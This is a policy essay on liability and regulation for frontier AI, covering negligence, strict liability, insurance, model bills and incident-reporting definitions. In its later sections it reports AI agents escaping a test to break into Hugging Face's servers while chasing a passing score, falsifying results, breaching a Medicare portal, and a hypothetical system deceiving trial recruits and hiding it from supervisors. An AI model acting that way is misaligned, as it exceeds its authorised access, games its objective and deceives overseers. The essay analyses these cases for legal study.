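A withdrawal order may prevent further harm, but people the model has already harmed must sue for compensation. In the United States, the only claim that clearly applies to AI developers is negligence, which requires proof of carelessness. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that developers should pay for the harm their models cause, however careful they were. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule but wants courts to improve it. The two American law professors agree that the present rules do too little about catastrophes.

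### Does negligence ask the right question?

If a driver hits someone, a court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects judges to treat AI the same way. They would check whether the developer ran the usual tests and added the usual safeguards, but not whether it should have released a model that nobody fully understands. If someone jailbroke the model to run a huge scam, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

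Weil adds that negligence gives a firm no reason to invent new precautions, much as the *Feldman* rule gives it little reason to look for unknown dangers. A firm that already takes reasonable care would save nothing in damages by developing a better safeguard. He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

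Ramakrishnan replies that courts can and do treat the decision to go ahead as negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. A developer that told a jury nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour would invite the question of why it released the model. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence, and all have claimed instead that they took reasonable precautions.

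He accepts that judges sometimes refuse to question whether people should engage in an activity at all, as with driving, but expects them to be less forgiving of a dangerous AI release because society has not accepted that risk. This is plausible for a chatbot that encourages a child to kill himself, but less certain for a model that is useful to millions of people and helps one of them attack a power station.

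His main change to negligence law would make carelessness easier to prove. If a model had clearly malfunctioned, for instance by endorsing a user's delusion that his mother was plotting to kill him, a jury could infer carelessness from that behaviour alone. The victim would not need expert witnesses, who may be hard to find because many specialists have worked for the developers or depend on them for access to models. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

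A second change would help victims of purely financial or emotional harm, which negligence law rarely compensates. Under current law, if a company carelessly released an AI sales agent that defrauded a customer, the customer might have no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan would require developers to take care that their agents do not do anything that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

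### Useful answers that a developer might stop giving

His main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model did while receiving only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and a medical chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, after which the patient dies. A developer that had to pay in every such case would make its models refuse many useful requests.

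Suppose a model's answers to one type of medical question produce $10 million in benefits and $3 million in harm each year, and the developer earns $1 million of the benefits. Society gains $7 million a year. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $2 million a year and stop providing the answers. Under negligence, a court that weighed the benefits would find the answers reasonable, and the developer would continue.

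Weil thinks liability would hold back innovation only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, because otherwise customers would pay higher prices to cover the expected harm. This argument does not work if much of the benefit goes to people the developer can't charge, such as everyone who uses a piece of free software after a model has found a flaw in it.

His other answer is that governments should subsidise AI work that benefits the public rather than excuse developers from paying for harm. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change the decision about the medical question, because the developer would receive it either way and would still lose $2 million a year by answering. Only a subsidy for that particular kind of answer would help, and no government could run one for every use of a general-purpose model. For everyday uses, this seems a decisive reason to prefer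 a negligence rule.

It matters less if strict liability applies only to extreme dangers. Ramakrishnan considers a rule covering only harm from abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens, but thinks courts would struggle to decide which abilities count. A model that can attack a power grid on its own presumably does, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, would count. Security teams need those abilities too. As more models acquire them, publishing another one might help defenders more than attackers, and strict liability would not account for that benefit.

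### When the harm is more than the firm owns

A judgment-proof firm, one that could not pay the damages a court would award, responds differently to strict liability and negligence. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability, the firm would lose everything if either disaster happened, so it would choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, the firm would owe nothing if the safer choice persuaded a jury that it had been careful, which it might. Negligence also gives the firm's lawyers an argument for safety to take to management.

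In his second example, a firm worth $5 billion chooses between three levels of safety, and a disaster would cause a loss of $200 billion. He does not work out the totals, which are less favourable to a negligence rule than he suggests. Below, the firm's cost is its spending on safety plus the chance of disaster times $5 billion. The cost to society is calculated the same way, but with the full $200 billion loss.

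| Level of safety | Spending | Chance of disaster | Firm's cost under strict liability | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive level is best for society, but a strictly liable firm would choose the basic one. A negligence rule does better if courts accept the advanced level as reasonable care, because the firm would then spend $50 million and owe nothing. But if courts required the comprehensive level, the firm would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected legal bill of at most $100 million, so it would choose the basic level and risk bankruptcy. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability for this firm only if courts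 set the standard below the level that is best for society.

A firm that has caused a disaster and is waiting for a judgment that would bankrupt it also has little left to lose, so it might rush out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan concludes that no liability rule can deal with harms this large, and that government or independent experts must be able to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind because highly dangerous abilities are now emerging.

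### Charging a near miss with the catastrophe

Weil thinks liability can still work if courts award damages for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. They could do this after a near miss, a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse. In his example, an AI system cannot honestly recruit enough volunteers for a drug trial, so it deceives people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 in harm. If the jury also found that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $2 billion. Weil would divide that amount among the victims as punitive damages, adding $20 million to each award.

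That example leaves out how likely the accident was. If the system had only a 1% chance of causing an accident that ended in court, the company could expect to pay $20 million on average for a $2 billion risk. To charge for the full risk, the court has to divide the expected loss by that chance.

Suppose a developer's conduct carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss and a 1 in 100 chance of an accident small enough for a court to compensate. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion. A court can charge the developer for that risk only when the smaller accident happens, which is one time in 100, so it has to charge $100 billion each time. Over 10,000 repetitions there would be about 100 such accidents and one catastrophe, so the payments would total $10 trillion.

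The court needs the size of the catastrophe, its probability and the probability of the accident. With the loss fixed at $10 trillion, the correct charge depends on the other two:

| Chance of catastrophe | Accident chance 1 in 10 | Accident chance 1 in 100 | Accident chance 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
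| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |

The accident rate is the easiest to estimate, because investigators can count accidents across similar systems. But if they find one accident in 100 uses, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. The size of the loss depends on the scenario and on the value placed on a life. The chance of catastrophe is the least reliable figure. Estimates by the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 survey differed by a factor of six for the risk from AI as a whole, and a jury would need a figure for one system.

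A jury could simplify this by asking what share of accidents like this one would have turned into a catastrophe, which is 1 in 100 in the example. This is a better question because witnesses can examine what stopped the accident from getting worse. In the Hugging Face break-in, it would matter that the agents were trying to get a passing score and that some outside process probably ended most of their runs.

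Weil points out that the jury will have seen how the system failed, while regulators must estimate the same risks earlier and with less information. Both points are fair, but a regulator can often manage with a rougher estimate. To require a $5 million test, it needs only to believe that the risk is above the break-even threshold, while a jury has to name a sum. In a reply to another scholar, published by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil argues that liability works without prior agreement on how large AI's risks are. That is true of ordinary compensation, which follows the harm that occurred, but not of near-miss damages.

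A firm worth $50 billion also cannot pay $100 billion. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes that cause up to 1,000 times as much harm as a firm and its insurers could pay for. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, he thinks the method would probably fail for the most extreme risks. The example has 100, so a firm that could pay $50 billion could be charged in full only for catastrophes that cause up to $5 trillion in harm.

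Partial payment would still change the firm's behaviour a great deal. Without near-miss damages, the catastrophe adds only $5 million to the firm's expected legal bill, because the firm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50 billion. Near-miss damages would add about $500 million more. The firm would then have good reason to spend $100 million on a precaution that removed the risk of both the catastrophe and the near miss, which it would otherwise refuse to buy.

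The firm might instead pay for a safety measure that prevented only the small accidents. If the measure cut their probability to 1 in 1,000 and left the danger of catastrophe unchanged, the firm's expected payment for near misses would fall from $500 million to $50 million. The correct charge per accident would rise to $1 trillion, which the firm also could not pay. Weil acknowledges that precautions against small accidents may not reduce the larger risk as much, but he sees no strong reason to expect such a difference.

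American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop for these cases. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's drug trial award is 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. State courts and legislatures can rewrite the ordinary rules on punitive damages, as Weil notes, but they cannot override the Constitution. A penalty set in advance by statute and paid to the state might have a better chance of being upheld, though courts could find that excessive too.

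### Misuse, theft and published weights

In many of the worst scenarios, someone other than the developer decides to do harm. Negligence law can already hold a firm liable for a crime that its carelessness made possible. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the American anthrax attacks of 2001, Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory working with anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft. Ramakrishnan would apply the same reasoning to a developer that let a thief take a dangerous model.

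Product liability would probably not apply in that case, because it covers only products that someone sells or distributes. For the same reason, it would probably not cover a model that a developer lends to an outside tester or uses only inside the company. Hugging Face would have had difficulty bringing a product liability claim, since most of the agents that broke into its servers ran on a research model that OpenAI had never sold.

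Strict liability fits fairly well when a developer's own agents escape during a test. The argument about lost benefits is weakest here because no customer was using the agents. The developer also controlled the safeguards and should have records showing what happened. Strict liability might discourage developers from testing models with safeguards switched off, which is how they discover some of the dangers, but it would also give them a reason to contain those tests properly. Negligence seems better for misuse by customers, because the developer's choice also affects harmless users, who far outnumber those who misuse the model.

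Open-weight models complicate strict liability because victims may never discover which model an attacker used. Suppose a developer expects its model to cause $100 million of harm if it keeps the model on its own servers, and $200 million if it publishes the weights. Victims can identify the model 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $80 million if it kept the model on its servers but only $40 million if it published the weights, so the more dangerous choice would cost it less.

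Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is less prone to this problem, because publishing a dangerous model without a good reason may itself be careless. In the example, a developer that hosted the model with proper safeguards might owe nothing, while one that published it carelessly would still expect to pay $40 million. Weil accepts that lawsuits cannot address some effects of open release. For example, if one company's published model helped rivals catch up, and a market leader then rushed out an unsafe product, nobody could plausibly sue the first company for the resulting harm. He thinks this may justify regulating open release directly.

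### Two model bills

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two draft bills for state legislatures that would settle some of these questions. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would bring frontier models under existing product law.

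| | Catastrophic harm bill | Product liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | A catastrophic harm, and that a frontier model caused it | Harm, its cause and a defect |
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Whatever the state's product law covers |
| Who can be liable | Frontier developers only | Developers, distributors and companies or people who use the model |
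| Open-weight models | Reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release | The developer is liable unless it proves that an unforeseeable alteration caused the harm |
| Effect of following official rules or industry standards | None | Not a defence by itself |

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) supports the first bill on the grounds that victims cannot prove carelessness or a defect when only a few companies have access to the evidence. Part of the objection about useful services does not apply to this bill, because a developer would not be strictly liable for harms short of a catastrophe, such as one stolen wallet or one wrong diagnosis.

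However, the bill counts deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models over any 12 months, so small harms can add up to the threshold. If a company's chatbots contributed to 60 deaths in spring and 40 in autumn, the total would reach it even if no single event had killed many people. A family bereaved in spring might have no claim under the bill until others had died. A single disaster that killed 99 people would fall outside the bill unless it also met another threshold.

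The bill also doesn't deal with judgment-proof firms, which can't pay for all the harm they cause. It doesn't require insurance or charge developers for near misses. It would give a developer worth $50 billion more reason to avoid a $5 billion cyberattack, but once a loss exceeded $50 billion, the firm would pay nothing more if the loss were larger.

The five-year limit for open-weight models also looks too generous, since nobody can recall the weights and the bill sets no similar limit for hosted models. A five-year-old model will often be far behind the best new ones, but some dangerous knowledge does not go out of date, and later users may combine an old model with better tools.

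The product liability bill is less strict than its name suggests. The victim would still have to prove a defect, and a court would consider how well the developer had tested the model, protected its weights and ensured that people could intervene, much as it would in a negligence case. The bill's clearest effect would be to settle whether a model is a product. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) accuses the largest companies of exploiting the uncertainty over that question.

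The bill could also make a hobbyist pay for all of a harm that a developer helped cause. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a hobbyist who downloads a free model and builds it into an app that later contributes to a suicide. Under the bill, anyone who uses a model or makes it available is a "deployer", and each party that helped cause the harm can be liable for all of it. The plaintiff could collect everything from the hobbyist, who would then have to recover the developer's share. The catastrophic harm bill avoids this by exempting independent users, app makers and universities.

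One part of the product bill addresses companies' reluctance to create evidence that could be used against them in court. Tsalidis would require developers to keep test results and incident reports for six years, and would let a court assume the worst if the records were missing. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also proposes safety documentation, drawing on the rules for nuclear energy and aviation software. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further and make a firm pay extra damages for causing harm that it had failed to investigate or disclose. Directors could be personally liable for a catastrophe if they had never hired independent investigators.

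### Should a safety audit protect a developer from lawsuits?

The AI LEAD Act of 2025, introduced in the US Senate by Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would create a federal right to sue AI developers. Ramakrishnan describes this right as based on product liability principles. With a national rule, victims' claims would not depend on how each state's judges classify software.

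Other bills would protect developers that meet certain conditions. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 3444 in April 2026. The bill would limit lawsuits over harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Because recklessness is worse than ordinary carelessness, a merely careless developer could be liable for one death but protected if it caused a hundred. This is hard to justify, since the largest harms most need preventing.

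An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let a developer use certification by a private body approved by the state's attorney general as a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. Companies would know in advance what they had to do, and they would have a reason to submit to an audit without audits being compulsory. But if auditors caught 80% of dangerous models, a complete defence would leave the victims of the other 20% without a claim.

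A better rule would treat a passed audit as evidence of reasonable care, which the victim could rebut. The developer should lose that protection if it withheld information from the auditor or ignored a danger it discovered later. Tsalidis is stricter, since complying with official rules or industry standards would not by itself defeat a claim under the product bill. That approach avoids rewarding weak audits but gives companies less reason to pay for good ones.

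Companies can also try to limit their liability by contract. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes how software makers usually disclaim liability in the terms that customers must accept. Those terms do not normally bind people who never accepted them but are injured by the software. Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills would override the terms for customers too, and would stop frontier developers from making smaller companies cover their legal costs.

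### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

Requiring a judgment-proof firm to buy insurance is one way to make it take more account of the harm it might do. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could not find an affordable policy, or persuade investors to put up enough money instead, could not release the model.

If the law required $20 billion of insurance, an insurer that put the chance of a full payout at 0.1% a year would need $20 million a year to cover its expected losses. At 1%, it would need $200 million. With so little past data, a cautious insurer would charge towards the upper end. The developer could then save up to $180 million a year, before any accident occurred, by convincing the insurer that its safeguards worked.

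Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably will not work without liability. A company that does not expect to lose lawsuits has little to insure. Their warning is also a reason to be careful with legal shields, because a shield that removes liability also removes the insurer's interest in safety.

Insurers may not want to cover frontier AI developers. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has let them exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI from general liability policies. The exclusion is optional and mostly concerns ordinary businesses that use AI. But if insurers hesitate to cover a shop's chatbot, they will probably be even more reluctant to offer billions of dollars of cover for a frontier model.

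The United States faced a similar shortage with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a large reactor must buy private insurance, now $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together provide roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that level, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything beyond it.

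If five frontier AI developers contributed the same $158 million each, they would raise only $790 million, less than the threshold for property damage in the catastrophic harm bill. To match the nuclear industry's shared layer, each would have to promise about $3 billion. The largest companies could afford that, and a shared fund would give each of them a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. However, they would also have to share the cost of accidents caused by an unsafe newcomer.

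Weil opposes copying Price-Anderson because its cap on liability removes the incentive to prevent losses above the cap. He thinks a cap made more sense for reactors, which governments know how to make safe, than for AI, where no known set of rules would guarantee safety. That is a strong objection to the cap but not to the shared fund. A legislature could require developers to contribute to a fund and still hold the company that caused a disaster liable for any damage the fund didn't cover, up to the value of its assets.

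Compulsory insurance would also give insurers a power much like a regulator's power to approve models before release. If the evidence about a model were inconclusive and no insurer would cover it, the model would stay off the market, as if a regulator had refused it a licence. But an insurer could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as already having too much money at risk, and it would not have to explain its decision or hear an appeal.

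## Are these tools too slow or too vague for frontier AI?

Critics say approval rules, withdrawal orders and lawsuits are too slow and too vague for frontier AI. They argue that AI improves so quickly that officials and judges will always be dealing with outdated models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that government regulators can adapt fast enough. He would let developers opt in to oversight by competing private bodies, in exchange for protection from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. Critics also argue that words such as "imminent", "serious" and "reasonable" leave companies unsure what they must do and officials unsure when to act.

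### Where the time goes

Before the law can stop a danger, someone has to notice it, someone with authority has to decide what to do, and someone has to carry out the decision. The time this takes varies enormously:

| Case | Noticing | Deciding | Carrying out | Growth in AI task length meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTN60DB airbag inflators | 2 years 4 months from the first report to an investigation | 6 months | Unfinished | 22-fold by the time of the order |
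| Garcia's suit against Character.AI | 8 months from the death to the suit | 15 months, ending in a settlement | Settled without a verdict | 8-fold |
| EU AI Act | Not counted | 3 years 1 month from proposal to adoption | 2 years 2 months until enforcement began | 330-fold |
| June order against Anthropic | At most 3 days after release | Within the same 3 days | Hours | Almost none |

The last column assumes that each year AI agents can reliably complete programming jobs three times as long as the year before, roughly the rate Bengio and colleagues reported for the year to February 2026. The five-year figure is only an illustration, but it shows why people worry.

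The AI Act best fits the complaint that these tools are too slow. When the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, ChatGPT did not exist, and the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations. Even so, the EU was ahead of most governments in requiring incident reporting for these systems. Only China had also made it compulsory by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

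A law that takes years to make can still last. In 1975, an American court interpreted "defect" in a case about truck wheels, and its interpretation still fitted Tesla's steering software 48 years later. Rules go out of date fastest when they refer to something that changes, such as an amount of computing power.

The danger can also grow while officials investigate it, because far more people can afford an attack once its price falls. Ball expected in 2025 that a costly AI ability would become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, an attack that needed $1 million of computing at the start would need about $46,000 after 16 months, NHTSA's target for completing both stages of a defect investigation.

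A hosted model's clear advantage over a car is that a recall decision is easier to carry out. Noticing a problem may be harder, because a car crash leaves wreckage, while an AI agent's failure may leave only a few lines in a very long log.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions the breach among several incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

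OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the breach and another 10 to 40 to tell the government, depending on the date of the discovery. A short reporting deadline could have reduced only the second delay. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them 15 days to report a covered incident. If the breach counted as a critical safety incident, the 72-hour deadline would have shortened the second delay by 7 to 37 days. OpenAI would have met the 15-day deadline if it discovered the breach on or after 26 August.

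Both deadlines start only when the company learns what happened. The reports would go to American officials, and neither bill's reporting clause requires the developer to tell the victim. Australia could have received a prompt warning only if Washington had passed one on or OpenAI had volunteered one.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows the same weakness. Hugging Face had locked out the last agents six days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, Anthropic found these cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, apparently prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. That is about one incident for every 47,000 runs.

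Regular searches could shorten the first delay considerably. If a developer searched its logs every week, and each search had a 50% chance of finding a given breach, the average delay would be about ten and a half days. A power to withdraw models helps only after someone has noticed a problem, but a precautionary rule could require regular searches. Liability would encourage them, since a jury would probably think a company careless if it never checked what its agents had done.

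### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British technology scholar David Collingridge described a problem that officials would face even if they acted faster. When a technology is new, a government can easily redirect it but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built their lives and businesses around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on motor cars, which worried mainly about the dust they raised from untarred roads.

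A simple calculation shows what is at stake. The percentages here are invented:

| When the government acts | Chance of choosing the right measure | Harm it can still prevent | Expected share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| After two years | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| After five years | 90% | 15% | 13.5% |

On these figures, acting at once and waiting five years are both poor choices, and acting after two years is much better. The dilemma is therefore a matter of degree, and a government can ease it by learning faster or by keeping its power to act for longer. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, which is another reason to host a new model before publishing its weights.

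Enacting the power in advance is one way to keep it for longer. If a law already in force let officials prevent half the harm after five years, instead of 15%, the expected share prevented would rise to 45%. Legislators would need to decide only who may act, on what evidence and for how long, so they could pass the law in 2026 without knowing which model will be dangerous in 2031.

The EU has just tried this. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, and that officials could interview companies' staff. Bot Mutiny reports that by 14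 October, ten weeks later, the office had judged the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and asked for more information. It had not announced a finding that either company had broken the law. Because the EU already had these powers, it didn't have to spend years legislating, but the investigation still took time.

Parts of the FRONTIER Act would also start slowly. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the government would have until the end of June to set up a channel for incident reports, and large developers would not have to publish safety frameworks until January 2028. The emergency powers in section 8 have no such waiting period.

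Orders that expire let officials act before they have good evidence, because a mistake costs less. The 45-day shutdown in the earlier example cost $2.25 billion. At the same daily rate, a year-long one would cost about $18 billion. But 45 days may be too short to find out what happened. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in published their findings 38 days after OpenAI noticed it, and they had not examined how training produced the behaviour.

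Courts are slower still, but liability can deter a company before any verdict, because a company deciding whether to release a model today has a reason to consider lawsuits it may lose in three years. If it discounts future costs at 7% a year, a $1 billion judgment in three years counts as about $816 million now, so the delay removes less than a fifth of the deterrent. Doubt about the law can remove much more. If the company sees only a 30% chance that a court will treat its model as a product, and expects to win otherwise, the same judgment counts as about $245 million. A company without the assets to pay the judgment has even less reason to worry about it.

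The complaint about speed is therefore strongest against laws that legislators start writing after a disaster, and against recalls that need a long investigation and a cooperative company. It is also a good objection to approving each model version separately. Ball notes that developers already adjust their models' weights slightly almost every week, far too often for a 30-day review. The complaint is weak against an order to switch off a hosted model under an existing law.

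The obvious solution is to review only important changes, but then someone has to define them. The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report for any "substantial modification", which it defines partly as "a significant change in how such model is deployed". It gives officials 180 days to write more exact criteria.

### Three definitions and two real cases

To see how much vague wording matters, one can apply it to events that have already happened. An official could order a shutdown under the Kill Switch Act only after a "covered incident", and could use section 8 of the FRONTIER Act only against an "imminent catastrophic risk". The EU's AI Act requires developers to report a "serious incident". The likely answers for the break-in at Hugging Face and the jailbreak of Fable 5 are:

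| Legal term | Hugging Face break-in | Fable 5 jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Covered incident | Probably not, because it began in a test | No |
| Imminent catastrophic risk | Arguable; the conduct fits but the scale may not | Doubtful, unless a universal jailbreak was likely to follow |
| Serious incident | Arguable; it depends on the damage and on whether the law covers tests | No, since it led to no known harm |

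(These answers leave aside the Kill Switch Act's revenue test, which as written would exempt every new model.)

### The break-in under each law

The Kill Switch Act excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as structured testing that, among other things, takes place in a controlled environment. OpenAI's agents had left theirs, so a government lawyer could argue that the attack was no longer part of a test. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing" and does not require a controlled environment for it. The text gives their reading some support, but it would let developers with worse containment describe more damage as testing.

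The government would also have to fit the attack into one of the bill's four categories. The agents killed nobody, and there is no sign that they caused $100 million in economic damage. The closest fit is a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI did not intend a break-in, but it could argue that the agents were still pursuing the goal it had given them, a passing score, and had only chosen a bad way to get it. In response, the government could cite the bill's examples, which include a system that changes safety restrictions without permission.

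The test would not protect OpenAI under the FRONTIER Act, since the emergency power covers development and internal use. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the kinds of conduct the bill lists. The dispute would be about whether the risk was large enough, since the bill requires a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, and falls in share prices do not count.

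A government lawyer would argue that agents that attacked one outside company might attack a hospital next. OpenAI would argue that these agents were looking for information about a scorer and had taken four code repositories. Since the bill sets no minimum probability, a court could accept either argument. The attack was also over by the time OpenAI noticed it, so the government would have to show that the danger remained, perhaps because OpenAI planned to resume testing.

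The EU's definition depends on harm. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting Deployer Guide* lists four kinds that an AI system can cause directly or indirectly: death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The break-in seems to fit property damage best, but it is debatable whether copying private code counts as damage and how much damage is serious.

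Lawyers already disagree about OpenAI's duties. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the company had to report the break-in but that similar events in future might not have to be reported. The day after the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questioned whether the Act required it. OpenAI filed no formal report about another security incident, RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

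It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers such tests. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins. According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official said the law can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. In OpenAI's case, the Commission could also argue that the Act applies because about 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

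American state laws have a similar gap. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tested the break-in against it. Three of the definition's four categories require actual injury, death or very large losses. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get past controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

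Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They thought the test arguably met the requirement that it not be designed to elicit deception, because it was designed to measure hacking. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and thought a higher risk of catastrophe would be hardest to show. The outside investigators later found that agents sometimes falsified commands or results, which supports the case for deception, though the agents were mostly targeting a scorer rather than OpenAI's staff.

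The main fault of this definition is that a company may need a full investigation to find out whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of surprising events that reveal advanced abilities or security failures, even if nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by making any "loss of control" of a frontier model reportable without proof of harm, but it does not define "loss of control".

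### The jailbreak under each law

The Kill Switch Act would probably not cover the Fable 5 jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards on purpose, so the work was probably structured testing, and the model neither resisted a shutdown nor hid anything. The EU definition would not cover the jailbreak either, because it had led to no known harm. So although it took two models offline in the United States, it would not have required a serious incident report in Europe.

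The FRONTIER Act is harder to apply because two of its clauses seem to conflict. One covers a model that helps someone develop a cyber weapon by giving assistance that "is not publicly available". Anthropic claimed that weaker public models could do the same work, which suggests that the assistance was publicly available. But the other clause exempts information only if people can get it in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". The models Anthropic pointed to are foundation models, so their existence would not by itself meet that condition.

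A court could reconcile the clauses by treating help that any public model gives as publicly available, and applying the exemption only to textbooks, websites and similar sources. Or it could decide that Congress did not want each developer to excuse its model by pointing to competitors' models. The second reading makes sense if several companies release similarly dangerous models at once. But if, as Anthropic says, the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, the government would still struggle to show a risk of $1 billion in damage unless it expected a universal jailbreak.

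### Rules or principles?

Legislators can respond to vagueness by writing more exact rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with a rule that tells developers to test for dangerous abilities using a particular protocol. Rules give developers more certainty than principles do and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they encourage box-ticking and become outdated, while principles can adapt to new facts.

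The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations shows how a precise rule can become outdated. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a quarter each year, a model that needs slightly more than 10^26 operations today would need about a sixteenth as many in two years, and the law would no longer cover it. Officials could raise the threshold by regulation, but the bill gives them no power to lower it. The Kill Switch Act handles this better because it directs officials to update its definitions every year.

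Ball writes that many earlier thresholds also failed to capture reasoning models, which developers improve through large amounts of extra training after the initial run. The FRONTIER Act counts that later training too. Ball would go further and regulate companies instead of models, since a firm's identity changes less often than its products. That would also cover models that a firm uses only internally, such as the research model in the Hugging Face attack.

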